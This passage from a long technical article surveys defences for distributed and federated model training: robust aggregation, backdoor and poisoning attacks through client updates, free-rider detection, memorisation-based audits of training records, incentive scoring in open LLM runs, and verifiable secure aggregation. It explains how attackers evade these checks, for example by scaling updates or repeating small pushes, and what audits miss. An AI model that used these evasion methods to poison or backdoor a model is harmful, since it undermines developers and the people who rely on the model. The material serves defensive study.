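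Because the definition uses squares, a κ of 0.056 corresponds to an error of about 24% of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average. No rule can guarantee a smaller error when five of 100 nodes are dishonest.

The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit when well under half of the nodes are dishonest. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, tightened the bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum, which practitioners had long preferred, is robust. For the running example, their formulas put the smallest possible κ between 1.07 and 6.2 for Krum, and between 0.22 and 1.9 for Multi-Krum averaging 95 updates.

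The coordinator also has to choose f, the number of dishonest nodes to guard against. If it prepares for 45 instead of five, the lower limit on κ rises from 0.056 to 4.5, and the trimmed mean averages only ten values for each weight. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that preparing for more dishonest nodes than there are can make the model worse.

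### Unequal data set a floor

Robust aggregation works best when honest nodes agree. If they all compute the gradient on the same data, their updates are identical apart from rounding, and any rule with a finite κ returns nearly the right answer. Hospitals with different patients, for example, send different updates even if all of them are honest, so a dishonest node can send a wrong update that doesn't stand out from the rest.

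Allouah and colleagues work out what this does to the finished model. Training should end where the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss is zero. With a robust rule, T steps bring the squared length of that gradient down to at most

4κG² + 4L·(starting loss − lowest possible loss)/T

L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first does not. The first term contains G², a limit on the variance between the honest nodes' gradients. A better rule lowers κ, but no algorithm can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to (f/n)·G².

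In data parallelism, a coordinator can bring G close to zero by assigning examples to nodes at random. The remaining differences are due to chance and shrink as nodes use more examples. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean, and showed that the trimmed mean's error is then of the order of α/√k + 1/√(k·n), where α is the share of dishonest nodes and k is the number of examples each node holds. With 100 nodes, 5% of them dishonest, and 10,000 examples per node, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.001. Ignoring constant factors, the dishonest nodes add half as much error as the limited amount of data causes.

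Federated learning doesn't allow this remedy because the server cannot redistribute the data.

### Small pushes over many steps

Nodes usually compute each gradient on a small batch, so honest gradients vary from step to step even when the nodes' data are alike. If a malicious node shifts its gradient by less than this variation, the shift can't be detected in any single step, but the node can repeat it in the same direction every time. A poisoner can similarly hide small errors within a replay's tolerance.

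Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when a fixed share of nodes is dishonest, any rule that looks only at the current step can leave an error that remains however long training lasts. Such rules include the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

Their remedy is to have each node send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ

With β = 0.9, a running average shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 4.4 but leaves a steady bias at full size. If honest gradients typically vary by 0.2 around 1.05, their running averages vary by less than 0.05, so a node that keeps sending 0.6 stands out.

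Momentum helps only against differences that average out over time. A children's hospital has different patients from the others at every step, so its running average differs too. The method also depends on nodes keeping their identities. If an attacker could control a different set of nodes at each step, Karimireddy and colleagues' limit would apply to every algorithm, even those with memory. A phone that takes part in only a few rounds has little history to average.

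For unequal data, Allouah and colleagues add *nearest-neighbour mixing*. Before applying a rule, the coordinator replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With the false 50 and f = 1, each honest value becomes the average of the four honest ones, 1.05, and the false value becomes 13.3. The median is then 1.05, exactly the honest average. With the false 0.6 instead, the median is also 1.05.

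A false value does more damage when it is closer to the honest ones. If the fifth node sends 0.85, three of the five mixed values include it and leave out the honest 1.2. The median after mixing is then 0.96, which is worse than the median of 1.0 without mixing.

Mixing still helped greatly in Allouah and colleagues' tests. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 17 nodes, four of them dishonest. The digits were spread very unevenly across the nodes, and all honest nodes used momentum. Without dishonest nodes, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each method's accuracy under whichever of five attacks reduced it most. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

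| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Guessing would get about 10% right, so Krum alone gave the model no protection. Even the best combination ended 19 points below training without an attack. Four in 17 is a much larger share than the running example's 5%, and a smaller share should do less harm.

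### Honest nodes treated as outliers

Robust rules can harm a model even when nobody is cheating. Suppose three hospitals each treat a different disease and send the updates (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The average is (1, 1, 1), which improves the model a little on each disease, but the median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged.

Karimireddy and colleagues observed this with handwritten digits. Half of their training data showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on down to very rare ones. With no dishonest nodes, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common of the ten digits.

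*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules for combining updates in over 54,000 training runs on real medical data: heart-patient data from four hospitals, breast-cancer data from six regions and skin-lesion images from six centres. Groups this small are normal in medicine, but several of the rules don't work in them. Krum, for example, requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, where f is the number of dishonest members and n is the size of the group, so with four hospitals it cannot tolerate even one dishonest member.

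Hospitals lose influence when their updates are unusual. Among the heart hospitals, the smallest lost influence. It was in Switzerland and had 30 patients in the training data, and the rules gave it 49% to 66% of an equal share of influence. Among the skin centres, the largest lost influence, falling to 48% of an equal share under the median. Without any attack, a plain unweighted average scored 49.6% on the skin images, compared with 44.3% for the median and 23.2% for Krum. Clipping scored 49.4%, and it also came close to or exceeded the plain average on the other two datasets.

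Federated averaging normally gives more weight to clients with more data. Combining this weighting with a median can give one client control of the result. Of the six skin centres in Malkani's experiment, the largest held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median was always that centre's own value. When Malkani made this centre the attacker, accuracy fell to around 12%, close to random guessing. The coordinator can avoid this by first filtering the updates with every hospital counted equally, then applying the weights only to those that remain. Malkani also assumes that hospitals report their sizes truthfully, but a dishonest hospital could gain control by claiming more patients than it has.

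Malkani's runs also show that a test can easily make a rule look worse than it is. When the largest skin centre attacked, accuracy under the unweighted rules fell by 11 to 13 points in most cases. But 7.5 to 10.4 of those points would have been lost even if the centre had left without attacking, because the model would no longer have learned from its images. For most of these rules, the attack itself accounted for only 2 to 4 points.

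Accuracy averaged over all hospitals can also hide damage. One attack on the heart model used false updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. It barely changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median, because a small, well-placed change is enough to shift the middle of the sorted values.

These models were simple, and only the last layer of the skin classifier was trained. Larger models may behave differently, but telling an unusual hospital from a dishonest one is hard with any model.

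### How the rules compare under attack

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations. They divided each of two image datasets among the nodes both evenly and unevenly. The table gives averages for handwritten digits. The first column of figures covers eight attacks meant to ruin the model in general, so higher is better. The second covers seven attacks meant to cause a particular kind of error, mostly through backdoors, so lower is better.

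| Rule | Accuracy under general attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 77% |
| Krum | 58% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 69% |
| Median | 73% | 42% |
| Clipping | 67% | 74% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 19% |

Krum and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than the plain average against general attacks. On the second dataset, which consists of small colour photographs, all five rules beat the average, but only the median and FLTrust beat it by more than ten points.

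Much of the lost accuracy came from dividing the data unevenly among the nodes. Under general attacks, when nodes sent a gradient after every batch, the median kept 92% accuracy with evenly divided digits but only 52% with unevenly divided ones. FLTrust fell from 95% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is reliable when the nodes' data differ.

FLTrust does better because it doesn't rely on honest nodes being in the majority or agreeing with one another. In Cao and colleagues' own tests, a server with fewer than 100 trusted examples trained a digit classifier to a 4% error rate even though 60% of the clients were malicious. Plain averaging had the same error rate without an attack. FLTrust also withstood attacks designed specifically against it.

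However, the trusted examples have to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as the two don't differ too much, and Zhang and colleagues' server had the same kind of data as the clients. A hospital network would need clean, correctly labelled scans that represent all its members' patients. If the trusted set contains no children, a children's hospital may get low trust scores for honest work.

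### How serious poisoning is in deployed systems

Most of these tests assume that an attacker controls a large share of the nodes. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argue that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. At the $25 they estimate for a cheap device, those phones would cost over $6 billion.

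"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) estimates that an attacker could realistically tamper with the data on at most 0.1% of phones, or take over the training software on at most 0.01%. It tests plain averaging at these shares, using attacks stronger than earlier ones.

| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
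| Colour photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems too generous, since one client in 10,000 was enough to lower the character model's accuracy by ten points. They themselves call a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service.

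Their case for simple defences is much stronger. With a robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. One rule shortened any update above a fixed length and protected the model about as well as more elaborate rules. For groups of banks or hospitals, they argue that an attacker is unlikely to take over a member's training software, because members have professional staff and contracts with one another.

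This reasoning doesn't apply to open training runs. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, but an open run accepts strangers, and one stranger may register many nodes. Five dishonest nodes in 100 is 500 times the share of phones they consider it realistic for an attacker to take over. They also studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors.

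Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under similarly practical conditions. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. Clients had different data, computing speeds and connections. The server used plain averaging with no defence, as most real systems do. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list, only three offer a robust rule.

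Several backdoor attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong under ideal conditions became unreliable. On one table of hospital records, one attack kept working while three others mostly failed. On a table of purchases, another attack succeeded at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. On image and text data, several attacks still succeeded most of the time. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

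Random selection is one reason the attacks weakened. If the server in the running example picked ten of its 100 clients per round, 58% of rounds would include none of the five dishonest ones. But over 10,000 rounds, about 4,200 would still include at least one, so a patient attacker would have many opportunities.

Both studies suggest that laboratory tests overstate the average danger. They disagree less than they seem to, because Shejwalkar and colleagues offer reassurance about general damage, while the threat that remains in Chen and colleagues' results comes from backdoors.

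### Why backdoors are harder to stop

Honest nodes correct general damage without having to detect it. In the one-weight example, the average gradient of nodes A and B is 5w − 24, which is zero at the best weight, 4.8. If dishonest nodes add 1 to the combined gradient at every step, the weight settles at 4.6, where the honest gradient is −1 and cancels the added 1. The weight ends up only 0.2 below its best value, however long the attack lasts.

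Suppose the model has a second weight, u, that affects the prediction only when a scan carries a certain mark. No honest hospital has marked scans, so the honest gradient for u is always zero and nothing cancels the push. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same push of 1 moves u by 0.01 at every step, or 100 over 10,000 steps. The model's accuracy on ordinary scans doesn't change.

In this simple model, a median would stop the attack because the honest majority sends exactly zero for u. Clipping would only slow it. This may partly explain why the median roughly halved the success of targeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while clipping hardly reduced it. But a real neural network has no weight that serves only the mark. Honest nodes send small, varying numbers for almost every weight, and an attacker can hide a push among them.

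A stricter rule would catch more of these pushes, but it would also remove more honest information. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, its updates make the model better for those patients, but no other hospital's updates support them. The same is true of a poisoner's updates, so the server may not be able to tell the two apart from the updates alone. It would also need trusted examples of the disease or some evidence of what data the hospital used.

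## Finding nodes that skipped the work

A free-rider is harder to find than a saboteur because its updates do little harm. Robust aggregation limits how far a false update can move the model, but a free-rider gains nothing by moving it. Suppose four honest nodes return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth computes nothing and repeats the previous step's average, 1.05. The median of all five is 1.05, the same as the honest nodes' average. Krum, a rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, selects the free-rider's update.

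*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) studies free-riders, clients that return the weights they received. It proves, under simplifying assumptions about the loss, that free-riders only slow training down, and that training still arrives on average at the honest clients' model. If the five dishonest nodes in the running example did this, the weights would move 95% as far in each round, so the run would need about 5% more rounds. In experiments, training slowed only slightly when free-riders made up 15% or 50% of the clients. At 90%, the loss fell extremely slowly, but the final accuracy was still similar to that of honest runs.

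The harm falls mainly on the other participants, who supply the data and do the work.

### Looking for unusual updates

A server can easily catch a free-rider that returns the old weights, because the difference between the returned weights and the old ones is zero. Other free-riders add random noise to the old weights, repeat the model's last overall change, or copy another node's update.

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) ran the first tests of whether a server can recognise such imitations. Lin and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 100 clients, one of them a free-rider. One detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them, usually doing badly on unusual data. When the free-rider sent random numbers in a narrow range, the autoencoder reconstructed them better than it did any honest update.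 A more elaborate detector caught the random numbers but could miss a free-rider that repeated the last overall change. Lin and colleagues fixed this by also giving the detector the spread of the numbers in each update. But when 20 free-riders added noise, no threshold separated all of them from the honest clients.

They also assumed that a free-rider never does any work. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studies clients that start honestly and stop later, as a company might when its budget shrinks. In an earlier method, each client records how often each weight in one layer moved more than average during its local training. The server adds up these records over the rounds and looks for clients that differ from the rest, so a few honest rounds at the start can hide a free-rider for a long time.

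Nakamura's method judges each round separately. A free-rider can repeat the last overall change by calculating it from the last two models the server sent. The server has both models too, so it can calculate the record such a client would submit and look for clients with similar records. It still compares the clients with one another.

Nakamura reports the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of free-riders that a test catches with the share of flagged clients that are free-riders. A perfect score is 1. With one free-rider among ten clients, the new test scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The lowest score, 0.86, came from a table of personal incomes divided unevenly among the clients. In one of the five repetitions of that setting, an honest client's record resembled the simulated one by chance.

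In the running example, a test that flagged all five free-riders and one honest node in every round would score 0.91. So a server can't expel nodes the first time a test flags them, even if the test has a good score.

### What a model remembers

Training leaves a trace that is harder to imitate. A model usually does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this effect to check a developer's account of which data went into a model. They measure memorisation of a passage as

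M = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Suppose the average loss on unseen text falls from 3.00 to 2.98 between two checkpoints, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.01 to 2.90. M for that passage rises by 0.09, from −0.01 to 0.08, which suggests that the model trained on the passage between the two checkpoints.

The developer hands over the data in the order of training, the code and the checkpoints. The check then goes as follows:

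1. The auditor hashes the dataset to get a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one passage would change the whole order, so a developer cannot easily design false data to fit the finished model.
2. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the auditor picks 1% of the passages and measures how much M rose.
3. It compares these rises with those for unseen text and for passages from other parts of the run.
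4. It retrains any stretch that looks suspicious.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of other language models, and it was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

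The auditor can also estimate the largest share of the declared data that the developer could have skipped. The auditor ranks unseen passages by their rise in M and notes the range of the bottom tenth. Skipped passages should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall in that range. If the developer skipped half the declared passages, at least 5% of all declared passages should fall there. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about 10%. A high estimate is a reason to retrain the stretch, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the true share may be lower.

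These tests take as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. That figure assumes a 1% sample and that running a passage through the model takes a third as much computation as training on it. It corresponds to about four samples per checkpoint.

The method detected several kinds of false training record. When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, the weights changed suddenly at the join and the model's memory of earlier data ended abruptly. When they made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones, the model showed no sign of having just trained on the declared data.

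Secret additions are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which passages to test. Adding 50% more data to one stretch of training had no visible effect on memorisation, though the weights moved further than they should have. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss modest additions and small direct edits to the weights, so it can't rule out a backdoor. They offer no proof that it withstands new attacks. The memorisation effect weakens towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The auditor also needs access to the data and the weights.

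In the running example, a check of this kind would take as much computation as 13,000 tasks. A coordinator might also check each node's batches separately, because the model shouldn't have memorized the batches of a node that skipped everything. Choi and colleagues did not try this, and it would be of little use against a node that fakes only a few tasks. If a node fakes one task in 100, the model has still trained on 99% of its batches, and the smallest omission they tested was 5%.

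### Giving clients examples to learn

A federated server doesn't see its clients' data, so it can't test what a model remembers of that data. In *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), the server sends all clients the same 100 extra examples in each round. Honest clients train on these after their own data, and the server checks each update for signs of this extra training.

One test measures the updated model's loss on the extra examples. Another compares the direction of the client's update with the gradients of the extra examples and of 100 others that the server kept back. In a large network, the gradients of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so an update points partly along an example's gradient only if the client trained on that example. If the update's alignment with the two sets of gradients doesn't clearly differ, the server flags the client.

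The table gives F1 scores for 100 clients with similar data, when free-riders repeat the last overall change with added noise.

| Test | 10 free-riders | 20 free-riders | 40 free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the update | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Loss on the extra examples | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Length of the update | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Lin and colleagues' detector | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

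The direction test still works because it checks each client separately. The other tests look for clients that differ from the group, which is harder when 40% of the group are free-riders.

The direction test did much worse with very uneven data. In a trial with eight clients, including one free-rider, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.34. It fell to about 0.2 when honest clients added noise to protect their data. A free-rider can also pass the test by training only on the extra examples, which is far less work than training on a full dataset.

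Recasens and colleagues also estimated the mix of labels in each client's data from its update. The estimates for free-riders tended to look like an average of everyone's data or like no particular data. On images with 100 kinds of object, the method identified the free-rider in every round, even with the most uneven data. However, it extracts private information about the clients and, like the other tests here, requires the server to see each update separately.

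### Scoring updates by the change in loss

The operator of an open training run can test updates more directly, because it assigns the data and knows what they are. The company Templar AI built *Gauntlet*, a scoring system for such runs. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Anyone could join the run without approval.

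A *validator*, the party that scores the nodes, takes a small step in the direction of a node's update and measures how much the loss falls on some data D:

score = L(w, D) − L(w − β·Δ, D)

Here w is the current weights, Δ is the node's update and β is the step size. A useful update gets a positive score.

A copied update is useful too, so this score alone wouldn't expose a free-rider that copies. Gauntlet therefore assigns different data to each node in every round and computes the score on both the node's assigned data and random data. An honest update should usually score better on the assigned data, while a copied one should do so about half the time. The validator records +1 or −1 for each comparison and keeps a running average, which tends to be positive for honest nodes and close to zero for copiers.

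The size of the score varies widely from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks the nodes it tests in each round and turns the rankings into a rating for each node, much as online games rate their players. It multiplies this rating by the running average to get each node's overall score.

Quicker checks cover more nodes. Every node sends a few of its current weights, and the validator uses them to estimate how many steps the node has fallen behind. A node loses 25% of its running average each time it is more than about three steps behind or sends its update late.

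To calculate pay, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest overall score from every node's score, squares the results, and divides the money in proportion. Nodes with scores of 1, 2 and 3 would get 0%, 20% and 80% of the money. Someone with ten GPUs therefore earns more by using them all to run one strong node than by registering ten weak ones.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators scored five nodes per round and averaged the updates from the 15 nodes with the highest overall scores. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as one trained with an ordinary centralised method. In simulations, the rating rose for a node that processed twice as much data and fell for one that was three rounds behind. The simulations did not measure how reliably the comparison of assigned and random data exposes copiers.

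### What scoring would catch in the running example

If the coordinator scores five of the 100 nodes at each step, each node undergoes 500 comparisons in the run. Each comparison requires four loss measurements, one before and one after the update on each of the two sets of data. Each measurement takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same amount of data. If each set is a tenth the size of a task, scoring adds computation equal to about 6,700 tasks, or 0.7%. With full-sized sets, one comparison would take more computation than replaying the task.

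This check's power depends on how often honest updates win the comparison. Suppose they win 70% of the time and copied ones win 50%. After 100 comparisons, which take 2,000 steps, the coordinator could expel every node with fewer than 60 wins. This would miss about 3% of full-time copiers and expel about 1% of honest nodes. A node that fakes one task in 100 would win 69.8% of its comparisons, and 500 comparisons would be too few to distinguish that from 70%. Replaying 300 of its tasks would catch it 95% of the time.

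### Filtering nodes in the Covenant-72B run

The largest test of Gauntlet so far is the open Covenant-72B run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, before sending a compressed update. Replaying one update would have taken another 20 minutes on the same hardware, whereas scoring it required only a few loss measurements on small batches.

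The validator again compared how much each node's update helped on its assigned data and on random data, and gave the node a negative score if the update helped more on the random data. The system scaled the updates by their median length so that no single node could dominate the average. It accepted at most 20 updates per round and kept a few more nodes active than it needed, so that the extra nodes could quickly replace any that left.

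At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model, so the system discarded about 31% of the updates. The limit of 20 probably accounts for only some of these, since the average number of contributors was well below it. The report lists failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for rejection but doesn't give numbers for each. Nobody knows how many of the rejected nodes were honest, or how many free-riders got through.

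The finished model is comparable to centrally trained models of similar size, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. This is good evidence that the filter kept out seriously damaging updates, but weak evidence about free-riders, because Fraboni and colleagues' result implies that the model could have turned out well even with quite a few of them.

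### Contribution and correct execution

Gauntlet measures whether an update helps the model, not whether the node carried out the declared computation. A node can follow its assignment and still produce an update that doesn't help. It can also get a higher score by departing from the assignment, for example by training on twice its assigned data or finding a better learning rate, although it would then fail a replay. Lidin and colleagues want to encourage such departures, and an operator who only wants a good model has little reason to object. But the score would be of limited use to a regulator who needs to know which data went into the model.

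A poisoner can do all its assigned work, add a backdoor and still score well, because a backdoor doesn't have to raise the loss on ordinary text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scores don't detect, and to a single bad update that arrives before the node's score falls.

Honest nodes can also score badly. In the one-weight example, the weight is 3, node A's example has a loss of 16 and node B's has a loss of 1. B's honest gradient is −2, and a small step of β = 0.005 moves the weight to 3.01. This lowers the loss on B's own example by 0.02 and the loss on A's by 0.16, so B seems to have trained on A's data instead of its own.

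In an open run, such accidents should even out because every node gets a new random share of the same data in each round. But in a run among hospitals, the hospital with the most unusual patients might get a bad result every time, just as it can lose influence under robust aggregation.

A federated server also can't compute these scores on the clients' data, because it has no access to that data. It could use a public test set, but Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *ZK-HybridFL*, point out that the set may cover too few kinds of cases, and that repeated scores on it can reveal something about a client's training data. In their system, each node tests its model on its own private data and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated the loss correctly. This proof alone doesn't stop free-riders, because a node that returns the old model can truthfully prove that model's loss. They therefore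 add checks for updates that are trivially small or make no meaningful difference.

Validators can free-ride too. Bittensor's documentation describes validators that copy other validators' published scores instead of testing nodes, and still collect their fees. This is the verifier's dilemma again, and validators could prevent direct copying the same way nodes can, by committing to their scores before publishing them. Anyone could join the 1.2-billion-parameter run, but the validator with the largest deposit alone supplied the list of the 15 nodes whose updates counted.

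## Checking federated updates that the server may not read

In robust aggregation and the tests for free-riders, the server reads every client's update. But an update can reveal the client's private data, so some systems hide individual updates from the server, which rules out most ways of checking the clients' work.

### What an update reveals

Suppose the one-weight model also has a bias, b, so that it predicts w·x + b. Node A holds x = 2 and label 10, with w = 3 and b = 0. The prediction is 6, so the error is 6 − 10 = −4. The gradient is 2·(−4)·2 = −16 for w and 2·(−4) = −8 for b. A server that receives both can divide −16 by −8 to get node A's input, 2. Half of −8 is the error, −4, so the label is 6 − (−4) = 10.

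A real update mixes many examples, which makes the data harder to recover but doesn't make it safe. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed clients' data from their gradients.

| Check | Needs the client's data | Needs the client's own update |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | yes | yes |
| Same task for several nodes | yes | yes |
| Scoring by the change in loss | yes, or a public test set | yes |
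| Robust aggregation | no | yes |
| Comparing updates to find free-riders | no | yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | no | no |
| Attestation of the client's machine | no | no |

Replay needs the exact examples, because even a slightly altered scan gives a different gradient. But hospitals generally use federated learning because they can't share their scans, so they can't send them to a checker either. Giving the same task to several nodes would spread the scans even further. The last two checks in the table keep the data private, but proofs of training are still very slow, and attestation requires suitable hardware at every client.

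### Adding updates without reading them

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have updates of 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10 for one weight. They multiply these by 100 to get whole numbers and use arithmetic that wraps around at 100,000. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. The masks are 41,736 for A and B, 26,809 for A and C, and 58,427 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

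- A sends 90 + 41,736 + 26,809 = 68,635.
- B sends 100 − 41,736 + 58,427 = 16,791.
- C sends 110 − 26,809 − 58,427 = −85,126, which wraps around to 14,874.

The messages add up to 100,300, which wraps around to 300, the correct sum. The server learns nothing from a single message, because the same message could stand for any update if the masks were different. The protection is weaker in small groups, since two hospitals that work together can subtract their own updates from the sum and learn the third hospital's update.

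If a client drops out partway through, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining clients can reconstruct the missing masks. This takes several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the need to keep phones online throughout has limited the method's use at Google.

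Now suppose C multiplies its update by 100, from 110 to 11,000. It sends 25,764, which looks no more suspicious than 14,874. The sum becomes 11,190, so the average update is 37.3 instead of 1.0. The server may notice that the sum is too large, but it can't tell which hospital is responsible.

Lycklama and colleagues used this kind of scaling to plant backdoors in two image classifiers. The attacker controlled one of 30 or 40 clients in a single round. Multiplying that client's update by 30 for handwritten digits, or by 100 for colour photographs, was enough to plant the backdoor.

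### Proving that an update is small

A client can prove that the Euclidean length of its update is at most a limit, B, without revealing the update. It commits to each number in the update and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of the numbers add up to at most B². For example, the update (3, 4) passes if B is 6, because its squares add up to 25, which is less than 36. The client also has to prove that each number lies within a certain range, because the proof uses modular arithmetic, where the square of a very large number could wrap around to a small one.

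The server can add the commitments in RoFL without opening them, so it can confirm that the sum it recovers comes from the same updates that the clients proved to be short. RoFL also checks that the masks cancel, since a client could otherwise ruin the sum by using the wrong ones.

Proving a range for every number in an update is slow. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster system called RiseFL. The server draws about 1,000 lists of random weights. For each list, the client multiplies every number in its update by the matching weight and adds up the products. The squares of these totals are, on average, proportional to the squared length of the update, so the client only has to prove that the squares are small enough.

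Zhu and colleagues compared RiseFL with three earlier systems, using 100 clients, a model with 100,000 parameters and one processor thread per party. The times are for one round.

| System | Time per client | Server time | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 seconds | 19 seconds | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 502 seconds | 8,563 seconds | 37 MB |
| ACORN | 261 seconds | 5,091 seconds | 0.3 MB |
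| RiseFL | 9.3 seconds | 219 seconds | 3.5 MB |

The update itself takes 0.2 MB at 16 bits per number. EIFFeL sends so much more because its clients check one another's proofs. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version of EIFFeL, which may have been slower than the original. *EIFFeL* (2021) reports 2.4 seconds per round for a digit classifier with 100 clients, while Zhu and colleagues measured 16 seconds per client with only 1,000 parameters.

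RiseFL is faster partly because its check is less exact. An update of length 1.2B will very likely pass, while one of length 1.4B will almost certainly fail. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this lets a dishonest client do up to 1.24 times as much damage as it could under an exact check. With 9,000 lists of weights instead of 1,000, the figure falls to 1.08.

In the running example, with a model of 100,000 parameters, RiseFL would take each client about 26 hours over the 10,000 rounds and the server about 25 days on one thread, which a run could accommodate. With a million parameters, a client needs 79 seconds per round. If that time keeps growing in proportion to the number of parameters, a client would need about eight days per round for a model with 8.6 billion.

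The server also needs a way to continue after it finds an invalid proof. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Armadillo* that RoFL and the basic version of ACORN have to abandon the round, so one dishonest client could block training indefinitely. A more robust version of ACORN removes dishonest clients and continues, but with 1,000 clients it usually needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for each sum. The server has to wait for slow phones in each message round, and phones that miss a deadline drop out.

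Armadillo removes cheating clients in three rounds of messages. For an update of about 16,000 numbers, the proofs take a client about 15 seconds on a recent laptop chip, and the client sends 660 kilobytes. Ma and colleagues designed it for small models and consider large language models out of scope. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a newer design that avoids separate commitments by attaching proofs of length directly to the encrypted updates. It can also prove that an update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference.

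### How much damage a short update can do

If the server averages 100 updates, each no longer than B, five dishonest clients can contribute at most 5·B/100 = 0.05B to the average. This rules out the attack in which one client multiplies its update by 100. But the five can push in the same direction every round, and their pushes can add up to B after 20 rounds and 500B after 10,000. As under robust aggregation, honest clients will counteract general damage to the model but not a backdoor.

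Experiments by Lycklama and colleagues show this difference. With a suitable limit, no single-round attack succeeded. They then let the attacker control one client in every round. Its attempts to make the model misread ordinary sevens as ones succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. When it targeted sevens with a crossbar, which were rare in the honest clients' data, its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. An attack meant to make the model classify photographs of one airline's planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

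Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistence unlikely on phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices to have one chosen in nearly every round. Persistence is much easier in a group of hospitals, where every member may take part in every round.

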